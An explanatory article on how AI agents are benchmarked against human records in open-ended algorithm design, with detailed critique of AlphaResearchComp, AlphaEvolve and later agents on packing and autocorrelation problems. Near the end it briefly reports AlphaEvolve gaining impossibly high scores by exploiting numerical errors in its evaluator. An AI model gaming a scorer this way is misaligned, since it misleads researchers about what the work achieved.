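# Comparing AI agents with human researchers on open-ended algorithm-design problems

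## How a benchmark without a known best answer works

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of problems and a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Several research groups have built benchmarks to test whether AI agents can design better algorithms than human researchers have. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it write, run and revise programs. It works on each problem within a budget, which may limit its time, computing power, spending or number of attempts. A program then scores the result, and the researchers compare it with a score that people achieved.

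Most programming tests have a right answer. Every problem in the International Olympiad in Informatics, for example, has an intended solution, and a submission is either correct or incorrect. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) contrasts such contests with score-based ones. In one of its examples, the task is to choose a set number of deliveries from a large collection on a grid and plan a tour that makes each pickup before its drop-off. Any valid tour earns a score, and shorter tours score better. Nobody knows how short the best tour is, because finding it would take too much computation.

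Solutions to an open-ended problem get a score that can keep improving, with no known best value. Such a problem can still separate good programs from better ones after agents have passed the strongest people, whereas a right-or-wrong test can't measure progress beyond a perfect score. However, an open-ended score means little by itself. A tour length of 4,000 could be excellent or poor, so evaluators usually compare it with what people achieved on the same problem.

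### Circle packing as an example

Several of these benchmarks include circle packing. The task is to place n circles, which may differ in size, in a square with sides of length 1 so that no circles overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution lists each circle's radius and the two coordinates of its centre.

With two circles the best answer follows from a short calculation. Call the radii r₁ and r₂. Each centre has to stay at least its own radius away from every side of the square, so the centres can be at most 1 − r₁ − r₂ apart horizontally, and the same vertically. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is at most √2 × (1 − r₁ − r₂). The circles don't overlap only if that distance is at least r₁ + r₂. Putting the two conditions together gives

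r₁ + r₂ ≤ √2 / (1 + √2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

Two touching circles in opposite corners reach this limit of 2 − √2, whatever their sizes, as long as both fit in the square. For example, both can have radius 0.293, or one can have radius 0.5 and the other 0.086. The best any agent or person can do is match this limit.

No such calculation gives the maximum for 26 circles, a size that many groups have worked on. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, note that proofs of optimality exist only for some trivial cases. They do give a simple upper bound of √(n/π) on the sum of the radii, which is about 2.88 for 26 circles. The bound holds because the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. To reach it, equal circles would have to fill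 the square with no gaps, which is impossible, so the true maximum is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

The best packing found so far has a sum of 2.635983, according to Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, a record table last updated in August 2026. The record has risen repeatedly. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that Google DeepMind's agent of that name raised it from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of 0.07%. The most recent increase, in July 2026, was from 2.635977 to 2.635983.

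### What the evaluator does

The evaluator is the program that scores solutions. It works in two steps, which Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaResearch*, call verification and measurement. Verification checks that the solution obeys the rules. For 26 circles, the evaluator checks that each one lies inside the square and that, for each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the two centres is at least the sum of the two radii. If the solution passes, the evaluator measures it by adding up the 26 radii.

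A solution that breaks a rule gets a score that disqualifies it. In a public tutorial for AlphaEvolve, Google uses minus infinity. The evaluator also returns a note on what went wrong, which the model receives before its next attempt. The evaluator is outside the part of the file that the model may rewrite. Otherwise, the model could raise its score by changing how the program computes it.

Verification has to be stricter than the usual standard of optimisation software, which typically accepts a solution that violates a constraint by about one part in a million. If each of the 26 radii were too large by half of one millionth, their sum would rise by 0.000013, twice the July 2026 improvement. Berthold and colleagues therefore post-process every packing in high-precision arithmetic so that it satisfies the constraints exactly.

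### One run from start to finish

A run is one attempt by one agent, from start to final submission. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) gives an unusually complete log of one. Sander's agent consists of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 and a harness, which is about 400 lines of software that calls the model, runs its programs and keeps the results. The agent ran overnight on a home computer with a budget of $30 and worked on twelve values of n at once: 26, 32 and ten values between 101 and 114.

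The run began with a problem statement and a starting program. The statement set out the rules, the quantity to maximise and the required output format. The program scattered circles at random, used a standard optimiser to improve their arrangement, computed the largest radii that the resulting centres allowed, and repeated this from many random starts. The radii in its twelve packings summed to 59.39.

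The harness then sent the model the problem statement, the code of the best program so far, a scoreboard with the records, and a history of recent ideas and their results. The model replied with one new idea and a complete new program. The harness ran that program on all twelve values of n, with a limit of 120 seconds for each. A separate checker, which shared no code with the program and allowed no overlap, verified the packings and recomputed the sums. If the total had gone up, the new program replaced the old one. Otherwise, the harness discarded it but kept the idea in the history so that the model could take the failure into account in later proposals.

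The first rounds of Sander's run went as follows.

| Round | Idea | Combined sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Many random starts, each improved locally | 59.39 | Starting program |
| 1 | Disturb the best packing and improve it again, instead of starting afresh | 59.49 | Kept |
| 2 | Keep a pool of good packings and adapt the types of move | 59.66 | Kept |
| 3 | None (the model's reply contained no usable code) | – | – |
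| 4 | Start from a hexagonal grid of circles | 59.90 | Kept |
| 5 | Run several searches in parallel and let them exchange good packings | 59.96 | Kept |
| 6 | Tear out part of a packing and rebuild it | 59.96 | Rejected |

Four of the eight later proposals improved the total, by a combined 0.02. The rounds up to the fifth cost $4.96 and the remaining nine cost $22.76, so nearly all the progress came from less than a fifth of the spending. Yu and colleagues' agent also made fast gains on the same problem at first, followed by a long plateau.

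For the final submission, the harness took the best packing any program had found for each n. Sander sent the results to Packomania, which accepted ten as new records, with scores 2.4% to 5.4% higher than the human records they replaced. For 26 and 32 circles, the run matched the existing records or fell short by no more than a millionth.

The ten records for $28 seem less remarkable in light of the log, which shows that the starting program had already passed all ten old records before the model made its first proposal. Eight of the old records were also lower than Packomania's record for 100 circles, 5.2616, even though adding a tiny circle in a gap in that packing gives a larger sum. This suggests that few people had tried hard at these sizes. At 26 and 32 circles, where many had, the agent didn't win.

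Other agents use variations of the same basic loop. AlphaEvolve, for example, stores many earlier programs in a database, draws on several of them for each proposal, and usually asks the model to edit parts of a program instead of writing a new one.

People still decide what the problem is and how to score it, and estimates of how much work that takes differ widely. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and estimated that preparation usually took up to a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Well-posed mathematical problems are probably easier to prepare because their rules are already written down.

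### Why some tests have to stay hidden

A circle-packing run outputs a single mathematical object, and anyone with the coordinates can check all of it. The packing is equally good whether the program searched for hours or printed 78 numbers copied from an earlier search. Georgiev and colleagues rely on this in what they call search mode, where each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to look for a good object and receives the score of the best one it finds. Hiding test cases would not help, since there is only one case and the program's answer to it can be checked directly.

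The delivery problem is different because the result is a program, which has to plan good tours for requests that nobody has seen yet. If an agent knew all the test inputs, it could store a good tour for each one, and its program would score very well on those inputs but fail on any others. Some mathematics problems are also like this. In their generalizer mode, Georgiev and colleagues ask for one program that solves a problem for any n, and they score it over a range of sizes.

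An agent tends to score higher on the inputs it practised on, even if it makes no attempt to memorise anything. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 36 routing, scheduling, packing and similar problems, lets each agent write 64 programs in turn and pick the one with the highest score on a set of development cases. Some of the 64 will suit those cases by luck, and picking the highest score favours the lucky ones, so the chosen program's development score is likely to be too high.

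Held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which serve only to grade the final submission, deal with both problems. Sun and colleagues run the chosen program on a separate test set. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent submit as often as it likes during a five-hour run and returns a development score each time, but grades only the version the agent names as final. The grading includes new cases with different random seeds, queries or input graphs.

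### Who or what stands for the human

The human result with which researchers compare an agent's score is the human reference. If the agent's final score is better under the benchmark's own rule, that is a win, and equalling the reference is a tie. The benchmarks differ most in where the reference comes from, and there are five main kinds:

- A published record is the best value that anyone has reported for a problem, such as the 2.634 for 26 circles that Yu and colleagues credit to David Cantrell in 2011.
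- A contest field is everyone who entered a programming contest, typically around 1,000 people in the contests behind ALE-Bench, and the agent gets a rank among them.
- Experts given the same task do the work specifically for the comparison, as in the benchmark RE-Bench, where they have the same amount of time as the agent.
- A published method is a technique from a research paper together with its reported result, which is what an agent has to beat in ResearchGym, a benchmark for machine-learning research.
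- The authors' own code is the program released with a paper, from which Mang and colleagues delete the central contribution before asking the agent to write something better.

The win rate, the share of problems on which the agents beat the reference, can depend heavily on which reference is used. Sun and colleagues compared programs written by language models with two references on the same 36 problems. The first was a set of classical solvers, established optimisation programs that the researchers selected and tuned in about 30 minutes per problem. The models' programs beat these on 25 problems (69%). The second was the best solution known from the literature, which the models' programs beat on 3 problems (8%).

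Yu and colleagues report that their agent won on two of eight mathematical problems. This count alone doesn't show how close agents are to matching researchers. The two wins would be strong evidence of ability if specialists had tried for years to improve those records, but weak evidence if the records had been neglected, like most of those in Sander's run. The other six results are also ambiguous. Some of those records may be impossible to beat, as 2 − √2 is for two circles, and on others the agent may have fallen just short or gone badly wrong.

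## Eight mathematical problems and two wins: AlphaResearchComp

The agent AlphaResearch won on two of the eight mathematical problems in the benchmark AlphaResearchComp. Yu and colleagues published both the agent and the benchmark in November 2025. The agent used o4-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model that OpenAI had released that April, so the result describes the agents of 2025, not those of late 2026. With only eight problems, a reader can check every row of the table, and several rows look different after checking.

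### The problems

Yu and colleagues required each problem to have an exact mathematical objective that a program can evaluate rigorously, and a best human value in the literature that nobody had proved optimal. They took some problems from earlier work, including AlphaEvolve's, and collected the rest from online repositories and specialists. They think the second requirement leaves ample room for improvement, though some of the records may already be optimal.

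The eight problems are:

- **Circle packing, 26 circles.** This is the task described above, with Cantrell's 2.634 as the human value.
- **Circle packing, 32 circles.** The human value is E. Specht's 2.936 from 2012.
- **Distance ratio.** Place 16 points in the plane so that the largest distance between any two is as small as possible relative to the smallest. The scores are squares of this ratio.
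- **Spherical code.** Place 30 points on a sphere so that the smallest angle between any two, measured at the centre, is as large as possible.
- **Third autocorrelation inequality.** Choose a function on an interval, with negative values allowed, so that its convolution with itself has as low a peak as possible relative to the square of the function's integral. (The convolution at t adds up the products f(x) · f(t − x) over all x.)
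- **Autoconvolution peak.** Make the same peak as low as possible for a function that is never negative and has an integral of 1.
- **Littlewood polynomials.** Choose 512 coefficients, each +1 or −1, so that the polynomial's largest absolute value on the unit circle in the complex plane is as small as possible.
- **More sums than differences (MSTD).** Choose a set of whole numbers from 0 to 29 so that adding its members in pairs gives as many different results as possible, relative to subtracting them.

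### The agent and its filter

AlphaResearch uses the same basic loop as Sander's agent, with one addition. The model has to put its idea into words first, and a second model judges the idea before anyone spends computing time on it. One round goes as follows:

1. The harness picks an earlier round at random and gives o4-mini its idea, program and score. The model writes an improved idea in the form of a short research abstract.
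2. The filter, a separate model, rates the idea on a scale from 1 to 10. If the rating is 5.5 or lower, the round ends.
3. Otherwise, o4-mini edits the earlier program to carry out the new idea.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. The harness stores the idea, the program and the score so that later rounds can build on them.

Yu and colleagues write that the agent repeats this until its best score passes the human value or the rounds run out. An agent that won by a small margin might therefore have won by more if it had continued.

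The filter is the new part of the design. To build it, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to predict a paper's average reviewer rating from its abstract. The training data came from 24,445 papers submitted between 2017 and 2024 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They then tested whether the filter could tell which of 100 ICLR 2025 papers had ratings above 5.5. It was right on 72% of them, compared with 65% for human annotators (three published researchers with reviewing experience), 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 37% for the Qwen model before fine-tuning.

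The lead over the annotators is seven papers, which could easily be due to chance. Coin-flipping, which would be right half the time, is also too weak a baseline. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026) gives the mean rating of ICLR 2025 submissions as 5.12, with a standard deviation of 1.25. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about 62% of papers fall below the cut-off, so a filter that rejected every paper would be right about 62% of the time. One that accepted every paper would be right about 38% of the time, close to the Qwen model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The filter's advantage over rejecting every paper may therefore be only about ten percentage points, assuming that the 100 test papers resemble the rest.

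It is also unclear how much the filter helps during a run. The filter rejected 151 ideas in the first 400 rounds on circle packing. Yu and colleagues ran them anyway, and 108 (71.5%) failed to produce a working program. They take this as evidence that the filter is effective. But they also report that only 28.9% of attempts on this problem succeeded, and their wording leaves open whether that figure includes the rejected ideas. If it doesn't, 71.1% of the accepted ideas failed too, and the filter didn't separate workable ideas from unworkable ones. If it does, close to half of the accepted ideas worked, and the filter did help.

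A program that runs may still contain a poor idea, so passing this test doesn't show that the idea is good. The researchers also acknowledge that a filter trained on machine-learning papers may be less reliable in other fields, and all eight problems are in mathematics.

### The results

The table gives the printed scores. The margins are recalculated from them as a percentage of the human value, and a plus sign means the agent did better.

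| Problem | Better | Human value | Starting value | Agent's best | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 0 | 2.636 | +0.08% |
| Circle packing, 32 circles | Higher | 2.936 | 0 | 2.939 | +0.10% |
| Distance ratio (squared) | Lower | 12.89 | 15.55 | 12.92 | −0.23% |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.458 | 35.746 | 1.546 | −6.0% |
| Spherical code | Higher | 0.6736 | 0.5130 | 0.6735 | −0.01% |
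| Autoconvolution peak | Lower | 0.755 | 1.512 | 0.756 | −0.13% |
| Littlewood polynomials | Lower | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| MSTD | Higher | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 |

Of the six problems it did not win, the agent tied two and lost four. Three of the losses were by less than 0.3%, and the fourth was by about 6%. On the sphere problem, the agent's smallest angle was within roughly a hundredth of a degree of the human one.

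Both wins are also small, at about 0.1%. With them included, the agent finished within 0.3% of the human value, above or below, on five of the eight problems. The losses are still not negligible, because improvements to well-studied records are usually small. AlphaEvolve's improvement on 26 circles was 0.07%, and by that standard a deficit of 0.23% is substantial.

The wins appear valid. In the coordinates Yu and colleagues print for 32 circles, the outer circles stop two or three millionths short of the sides, so the agent did not gain by letting circles extend slightly past them. However, the records it beat were 13 and 14 years old, and AlphaEvolve had already beaten both earlier in 2025.

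### Where each run started

A final score is hard to interpret without the starting score. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), a later study of discrete optimisation problems, tests agents separately on building an algorithm from scratch and on improving mature human code. The first task shows whether an agent can find a competitive structure by itself, and the second shows whether it can understand a good solver well enough to improve it. AlphaResearchComp mixes the two kinds of task in one table.

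Both circle-packing runs began from nothing, with a score of 0, so the agent had to find the whole packing itself. The paper's appendix casts some doubt on this, because it prints a long circle-packing program under the heading for the initial proposal. That program already runs hundreds of random starts and refines each one. Its comments, such as "extended iterations" and "increased resolution", read like notes on changes to an earlier version, so the program was probably produced during a run and printed under the wrong heading.

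#### Littlewood polynomials

The Littlewood run began at the human value. Its starting program outputs the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a construction from the 1950s that guarantees a peak of at most √(2n) when the number of coefficients n is a power of two. For n = 512, this bound is √1024 = 32. The agent therefore tied the human result without improving on its starting program.

A peak of 32 is also not known to be the lowest possible. The average of the squared absolute value around the unit circle equals the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 512. The squared peak can't be lower than this average, so every choice of signs gives a peak of at least √512 ≈ 22.6. Any peak between 22.6 and 32 would have been a win. Yu and colleagues note that sharper constants are known for some special families and that they use √(2n) as "a clean baseline". It is therefore a convenient reference value rather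 than a record by their own selection rule.

A win on this problem would also have needed a second check, because the evaluator estimates the peak by sampling evenly spaced points on the circle. The true peak may lie between two of them, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

#### More sums than differences

The MSTD run also began at its reference, but that reference is wrong. Most sets have more differences than sums, because swapping two different numbers changes their difference but not their sum. *Sets with more sums than differences* (Nathanson, 2006) works through an exception, the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, which has 26 sums and 25 differences, a ratio of 1.04. The benchmark's starting program outputs this set, and the agent never found a better one.

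Yu and colleagues credit the value of 1.04 to Hegarty (2007), in *Some explicit constructions of sets with more sums than differences*, but his theorem is about the size of such sets, and the smallest set need not have the highest ratio. According to *A Classification of Small MSTD Sets in Arbitrary Fields* (2026), John Conway found the eight-member set, and Hegarty proved that no smaller one exists among the integers and that Conway's is the only one of its size, apart from shifted and rescaled copies.

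Hegarty's introduction quotes a better set from the older literature. It consists of all the whole numbers from 0 to 29 except 3, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 15, 18, 19, 20, 22, 23 and 27, so it is a valid answer to the benchmark's problem. It has 59 sums and 55 differences, a ratio of 1.073. The agent's 1.04 is about 3% lower, which makes this problem a loss and changes the tally to two wins, one tie and five losses.

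The problem isn't really open-ended either. The numbers from 0 to 29 have about 1.07 billion subsets, few enough for an efficient program on an ordinary computer to check every one within an hour. An agent that wrote such a program could have found the best possible ratio and beaten the reference. The limit of 30 makes this possible. Hegarty explains that without a limit, a simple construction turns any set with more sums than differences into others with ratios as high as one likes.

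#### The two convolution problems

Most of the agent's improvement on the third autocorrelation inequality, from 35.746 to 1.546, made up for a bad starting program. As printed, that program is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the fittest candidates, but it selects the functions with the *highest* scores when the aim is the lowest.

A flat function is a fairer point of comparison. A function with the value 1 on an interval of length ½ has an integral of ½, and its convolution with itself peaks at ½, so its score is ½ ÷ (½)² = 2. The agent covered about 84% of the distance from that score to the human value of 1.458. The figure rises to 99.7% when measured from the agent's actual starting point, mainly because that start was so poor.

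In the autoconvolution row, the starting value, 1.512, is exactly twice the agent's best value, 0.756. Doubling a function's width and halving its height keeps its integral the same and halves the peak of its autoconvolution, so the two scores could belong to equally good functions on intervals of different lengths. In that case, the starting program was already within 0.2% of the human value, and the agent's apparent gain was a change of scale. The match could also be a coincidence, and the printed scores aren't enough to tell which.

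### The metric excel@best

The first version of the paper reports its margins with a metric that Yu and colleagues call excel@best. It is meant to express how far the agent's best score lies beyond the best human score, as a percentage of the human score. For a single problem the printed formula amounts to

excel@best = d × |agent's best − human value| / human value,

where d is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better.

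The vertical bars denote the absolute value, and they are a mistake. They remove the information about who did better, so d alone determines the sign. The result is positive or zero for every problem where higher is better, and negative or zero for every problem where lower is better. An agent could never win on the distance ratio under this formula, however good its arrangement of points.

The error is easy to miss because the agent lost on all three of the minimisation problems where it didn't tie, and the formula gives the right sign for those losses. It gives the wrong sign for the spherical code problem, where higher is better and the agent lost. The formula gives +0.01%, but the paper's table correctly has −0.01%. The researchers presumably calculated that figure without the absolute value, and removing the bars from the formula fixes the error.

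The table also has an error in its first row. It gives excel@best for 26 circles as 0.32%, but the printed scores of 2.636 and 2.634 give 0.08%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded scores would give only 0.11%. To exceed 2.634 by 0.32%, the agent would have needed a sum of about 2.642, which is more than the best packing known in August 2026. The agent still won, but by about a quarter of the reported margin.

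A later version of the paper replaces these percentages with plain differences, such as 0.002 for 26 circles and −0.088 for the third autocorrelation inequality, but the column heading still has a percent sign. Anyone who takes the sign literally will think the agent's largest loss is less than 0.1%, when it is about 6%.

### From human researchers to rival agents

Yu and colleagues also ran two other agents on their problems. OpenEvolve is an open-source agent modelled on AlphaEvolve, whose code isn't public. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs too similar to earlier ones to save computing time, whereas AlphaResearch rejects ideas that its filter rates poorly.

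The researchers plot all three agents' progress over 1,000 rounds on four problems. AlphaResearch stayed ahead of OpenEvolve on all four and finished ahead of ShinkaEvolve on three. In a separate comparison on packing 26 circles, it did better than OpenEvolve and slightly better than ShinkaEvolve over the first 500 rounds. None of the three agents improved on the starting value for Littlewood polynomials or MSTD.

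The researchers ran AlphaResearch for 200 rounds on an autocorrelation problem with GPT-5, a stronger model, in place of o4-mini. The score improved much faster at first with GPT-5, but the two models ended at about the same level. The researchers conclude that the models have similar underlying ability on this task. One short trial on one problem is weak evidence for this, and the harness or the problem itself could also have caused the plateau.

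The two versions of the paper emphasize different results. The first version's abstract presents the two wins out of eight against human researchers as the main result. The later version's abstract leads with a stronger performance than other agents on six problems and mentions human researchers only in connection with circle packing. Its conclusion replaces the count of two out of eight with a comparison with AlphaEvolve. The later version still includes the table of human researchers' results and gives the win rate in the text beside it.

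The figure of six is hard to reconcile with the curves, which cover four problems and show ShinkaEvolve ahead on one of them. It does match the number of problems on which AlphaResearch improved on its own starting value.

Still, comparing agents with each other is probably the better test of what is new in AlphaResearch. Its filter is meant to avoid wasted attempts, which can be tested by giving agents with and without it the same problem and the same number of rounds. A wrong human value, like the one for MSTD, would not affect the outcome.

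## AlphaEvolve and its successors on mathematical records

Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve beat the human record on three of the problems where AlphaResearch fell short of it: the distance ratio, the third autocorrelation inequality and the autoconvolution peak, which appears to be the first autocorrelation inequality posed on an interval twice as long. AlphaEvolve's results came out in May 2025, six months before AlphaResearch's. Whether AI beats the human record therefore depends on the agent and its budget as well as on the problem.

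### The first set of problems

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a curated set of more than 50 problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems that led to new results and advised on how to formulate them. Every run began from a simple or random construction. AlphaEvolve matched the best known value in 75% of cases, improved on it in 20%, and fell short in the remaining 5% or so.

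These shares are hard to check. Davis (2025) points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the team published the statements of only the 13 problems with improvements, leaving out the 37 or more others. It is also unclear what the percentages count. Thirteen is 20% of 65, so either the set had well over 50 problems or a "case" is not the same as a problem. Several of the 13 problems cover two sizes, such as packings of 26 and of 32 circles.

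The paper does give full results for a separate group of matrix multiplication problems, where the aim is to multiply two matrices of given sizes with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. Across 54 combinations of sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the record on 38 (70%), beat it on 14 (26%) and fell short on 2 (4%). These shares are close to those for the main set.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. But the new method uses complex numbers, and a complex multiplication takes three real ones. Davis estimates that for real matrices it needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, so the Strassen-based method, which needs 49, would still be better.

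The two losses came at the two largest sizes. To multiply two 6 × 6 matrices, AlphaEvolve needed 156 multiplications, against a record of 153. Novikov and colleagues report that its programs often ran out of memory on problems larger than 5 × 5, which may explain both losses.

### The study of 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including Gómez-Serrano and Tao, published results for 67 problems. This time they also described the failures, even on problems they had tried only briefly.

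The researchers who tested AlphaEvolve did not use a single criterion for success. Most of the problems concern an upper or lower bound on some quantity, and the researchers compared AlphaEvolve's best construction with the best in the literature. They report that it matched the known value in most cases and improved on it in several, but they don't give a win rate. Some of the problems already had a proven solution, so AlphaEvolve could do no better than match it. On others, they describe AlphaEvolve as nearly matching the literature, which would count as a loss under a strict rule.

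AlphaEvolve did well where small changes to a construction produce small changes in its score, because a search can then improve step by step. On a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, for example, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than one based on the number of touching cylinders. AlphaEvolve was also effective on large families of related problems, such as packings. Georgiev and colleagues think it is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

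AlphaEvolve's performance also depended on the kind of answer researchers asked for. The Kakeya needle problem asks how to slide n thin triangles, each leaning at a different angle, so that together they cover as little area as possible. For particular values of n, AlphaEvolve beat an established construction within an hour or two. When the researchers asked for one readable program that works for every n, its programs did worse than that construction at large n. The researchers then suggested the construction as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve extended it to values of n that the original did not cover.

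One problem is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. Such hints make it difficult to say how much of a win is due to the agent. The few hours of preparation per problem don't include the years in which the researchers acquired the knowledge behind their hints.

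On a problem about sets of points in a finite plane, AlphaEvolve's sets were clearly larger than the best known ones until the researchers told it what size was possible. With only that hint, it found sets of about that size. In the three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction, which Tao simplified by hand into a better one that set the final record. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a subject expert than with a non-expert.

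### The first autocorrelation inequality

The first autocorrelation inequality has the same score as the third, but the function can't be negative. A simple formula gives π/2, about 1.571, which was once the conjectured minimum. In 2009 Máté Matolcsi and Carlos Vinuesa reduced this to about 1.510 by having a computer adjust the heights of the steps in a step function, which is constant on each of many short intervals.

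AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053 in May 2025. Georgiev and colleagues then told it about an optimisation technique from Matolcsi and Vinuesa's paper, and by November it had reached 1.5032. Another researcher tried a range of optimisation methods and could not improve on that, but two later agents did. The agent in *ThetaEvolve* (2025) refined AlphaEvolve's function to get 1.50314. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues reported 1.50287 in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, from TTT-Discover, an agent that had started from scratch. In late June 2026, the lowest value in *A curated collection of optimization constants*, a public table of records, was 1.502862.

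Yuksekgonul and colleagues also show how the same model can lose or win on this problem. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in three ways, with 25,600 attempts each:

- **Independent attempts.** The model made every attempt from scratch, and the researchers kept the best. The result was 1.51004, a loss to the human value by 0.02%.
- **OpenEvolve.** This agent builds new programs on earlier ones. It reached 1.50719, a win, although many of its attempts broke off early because its prompts had grown too long for the model.
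- **TTT-Discover.** This agent also builds on earlier solutions, and it keeps training the model on its own attempts at this one problem. The training favours the very best attempts over a good average, since a record needs only one. It reached 1.50287, at a cost of about $500.

Georgiev and colleagues beat the human value for only a few dollars by running AlphaEvolve many times with a cheap model.

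### The second autocorrelation inequality

The score in the second inequality measures how flat the convolution is. If g is the convolution of a non-negative function with itself, the score is

(integral of g²) / (peak of g × integral of g),

and higher is better. It can't exceed 1, because g² is never larger than g times its peak. To score close to 1, g has to be close to its peak almost everywhere that it isn't negligible.

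Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026), in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*, list the successive records. The main ones are:

| Date | Found by | Steps in the function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa | 20 | 0.8892 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 50 | 0.8962 |
| June 2025 | Boyer and Li | 575 | 0.9016 |
| August 2025 | Jaech and Joseph | 2,399 | 0.9414 |
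| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 50,000 | 0.9610 |
| February 2026 | ImprovEvolve, another agent | – | 0.9626 |
| November 2026 | MLAI-Yonsei, on a public leaderboard | – | 0.9637 |

AlphaEvolve held its first lead for about a month, until Christopher Boyer and Zane Li beat its score with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust all the steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. Georgiev and colleagues saw this result and ran AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours it had found that gradient-based methods work well, and several hours later it reached 0.961. A comparison with people in July 2025 would have shown the agent losing, mainly because its earlier run had been a quick experiment.

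The functions also came to have many more steps, which allow a better score but take more computation. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes agents that built on one another's solutions on EinsteinArena, a public leaderboard. One of their first improvements was to double the number of steps to 100,000.

Records are changing so fast that a benchmark's human reference can soon be out of date. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the best human score as 0.9015, although Aaron Jaech and Alan Joseph had reported 0.9414 five months earlier. The independent attempts with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.9344, which is above the first figure but below the second. TTT-Discover scored 0.9591, higher than both human results but lower than AlphaEvolve's 0.9610.

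In November 2026, Crmarić and colleagues proved that the score can get arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's ChatGPT found the proof in a series of largely autonomous chats, and the mathematicians simplified it. In their construction, the convolution has a vast number of separate plateaus of nearly equal height, which together account for almost all of its integral. One of their functions scores above 0.99 but has more than 10^(10²⁶) steps, far too many for any numerical search. The best score from a search was 3.6% below the limit, and a year of work by many agents had raised it by less than 0.3%.

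### Two problems with faulty scoring

In the third inequality, the function may take negative values. Novikov and colleagues stated the problem in terms of the convolution's largest absolute value and reported an improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557. *ThetaEvolve* points out that their code used the largest value instead, so deep negative dips in the convolution did not worsen the score. Under the stated rule, the human function and AlphaEvolve's both score substantially worse.

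Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems, and AlphaEvolve improved on the human value in both. In the absolute-value version, it lowered the value from 1.4993 to 1.4688. AlphaResearch's reference of 1.458 belongs to the other version. If AlphaResearch's evaluator used the absolute value, the agent's loss on that problem was about 3% rather than 6%.

AlphaEvolve failed on a related problem, where the goal is to make the smallest overlap between a function and its shifted copies as large as possible. This was the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, and they asked for a function directly because they had not yet thought of asking for search programs. AlphaEvolve kept producing highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant*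 (2026) has since given a function that beats the human record, so a legitimate improvement was possible.

### Circle packing

For 26 circles, AlphaEvolve raised its record from 2.635862 in May 2025 to 2.635983 by November. Several other agents then reached nearly the same value. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list 2.635982 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.635983 for both ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, which used a model with only 8 billion parameters. For 32 circles, AlphaEvolve's two results were 2.937944 and 2.939572, and TTT-Discover matched the second.

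Packomania's table did not reach 2.635983 until July 2026. The table may have lagged behind the papers, or some of the earlier packings may have contained tiny overlaps that their evaluators allowed. An agent that finds this packing today ties the current record and exceeds 2.634, the human value that AlphaResearch beat.

At sizes and shapes that fewer people have studied, agents still set new records easily. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, report 100 record constructions from an agent that ran for a few days, 97 of them packings. In one, 34 regular pentagons of side 1 fit into an equilateral triangle of side 12.9756, down from 12.9814. The researchers fix a minimum gain for each problem before the run, so ties and negligible improvements don't count. The total doesn't show the share of attempted problems on which the agent set a record, though, and packings seem to suit these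 agents unusually well.

### Why ties are common

AlphaEvolve tied on about three-quarters of the first set and 70% of the matrix sizes. In some of these cases, no improvement was possible. For instance, multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices provably requires seven multiplications, which Strassen's method already achieves. Davis raises the possibility that some of the unpublished problems also have no better solution.

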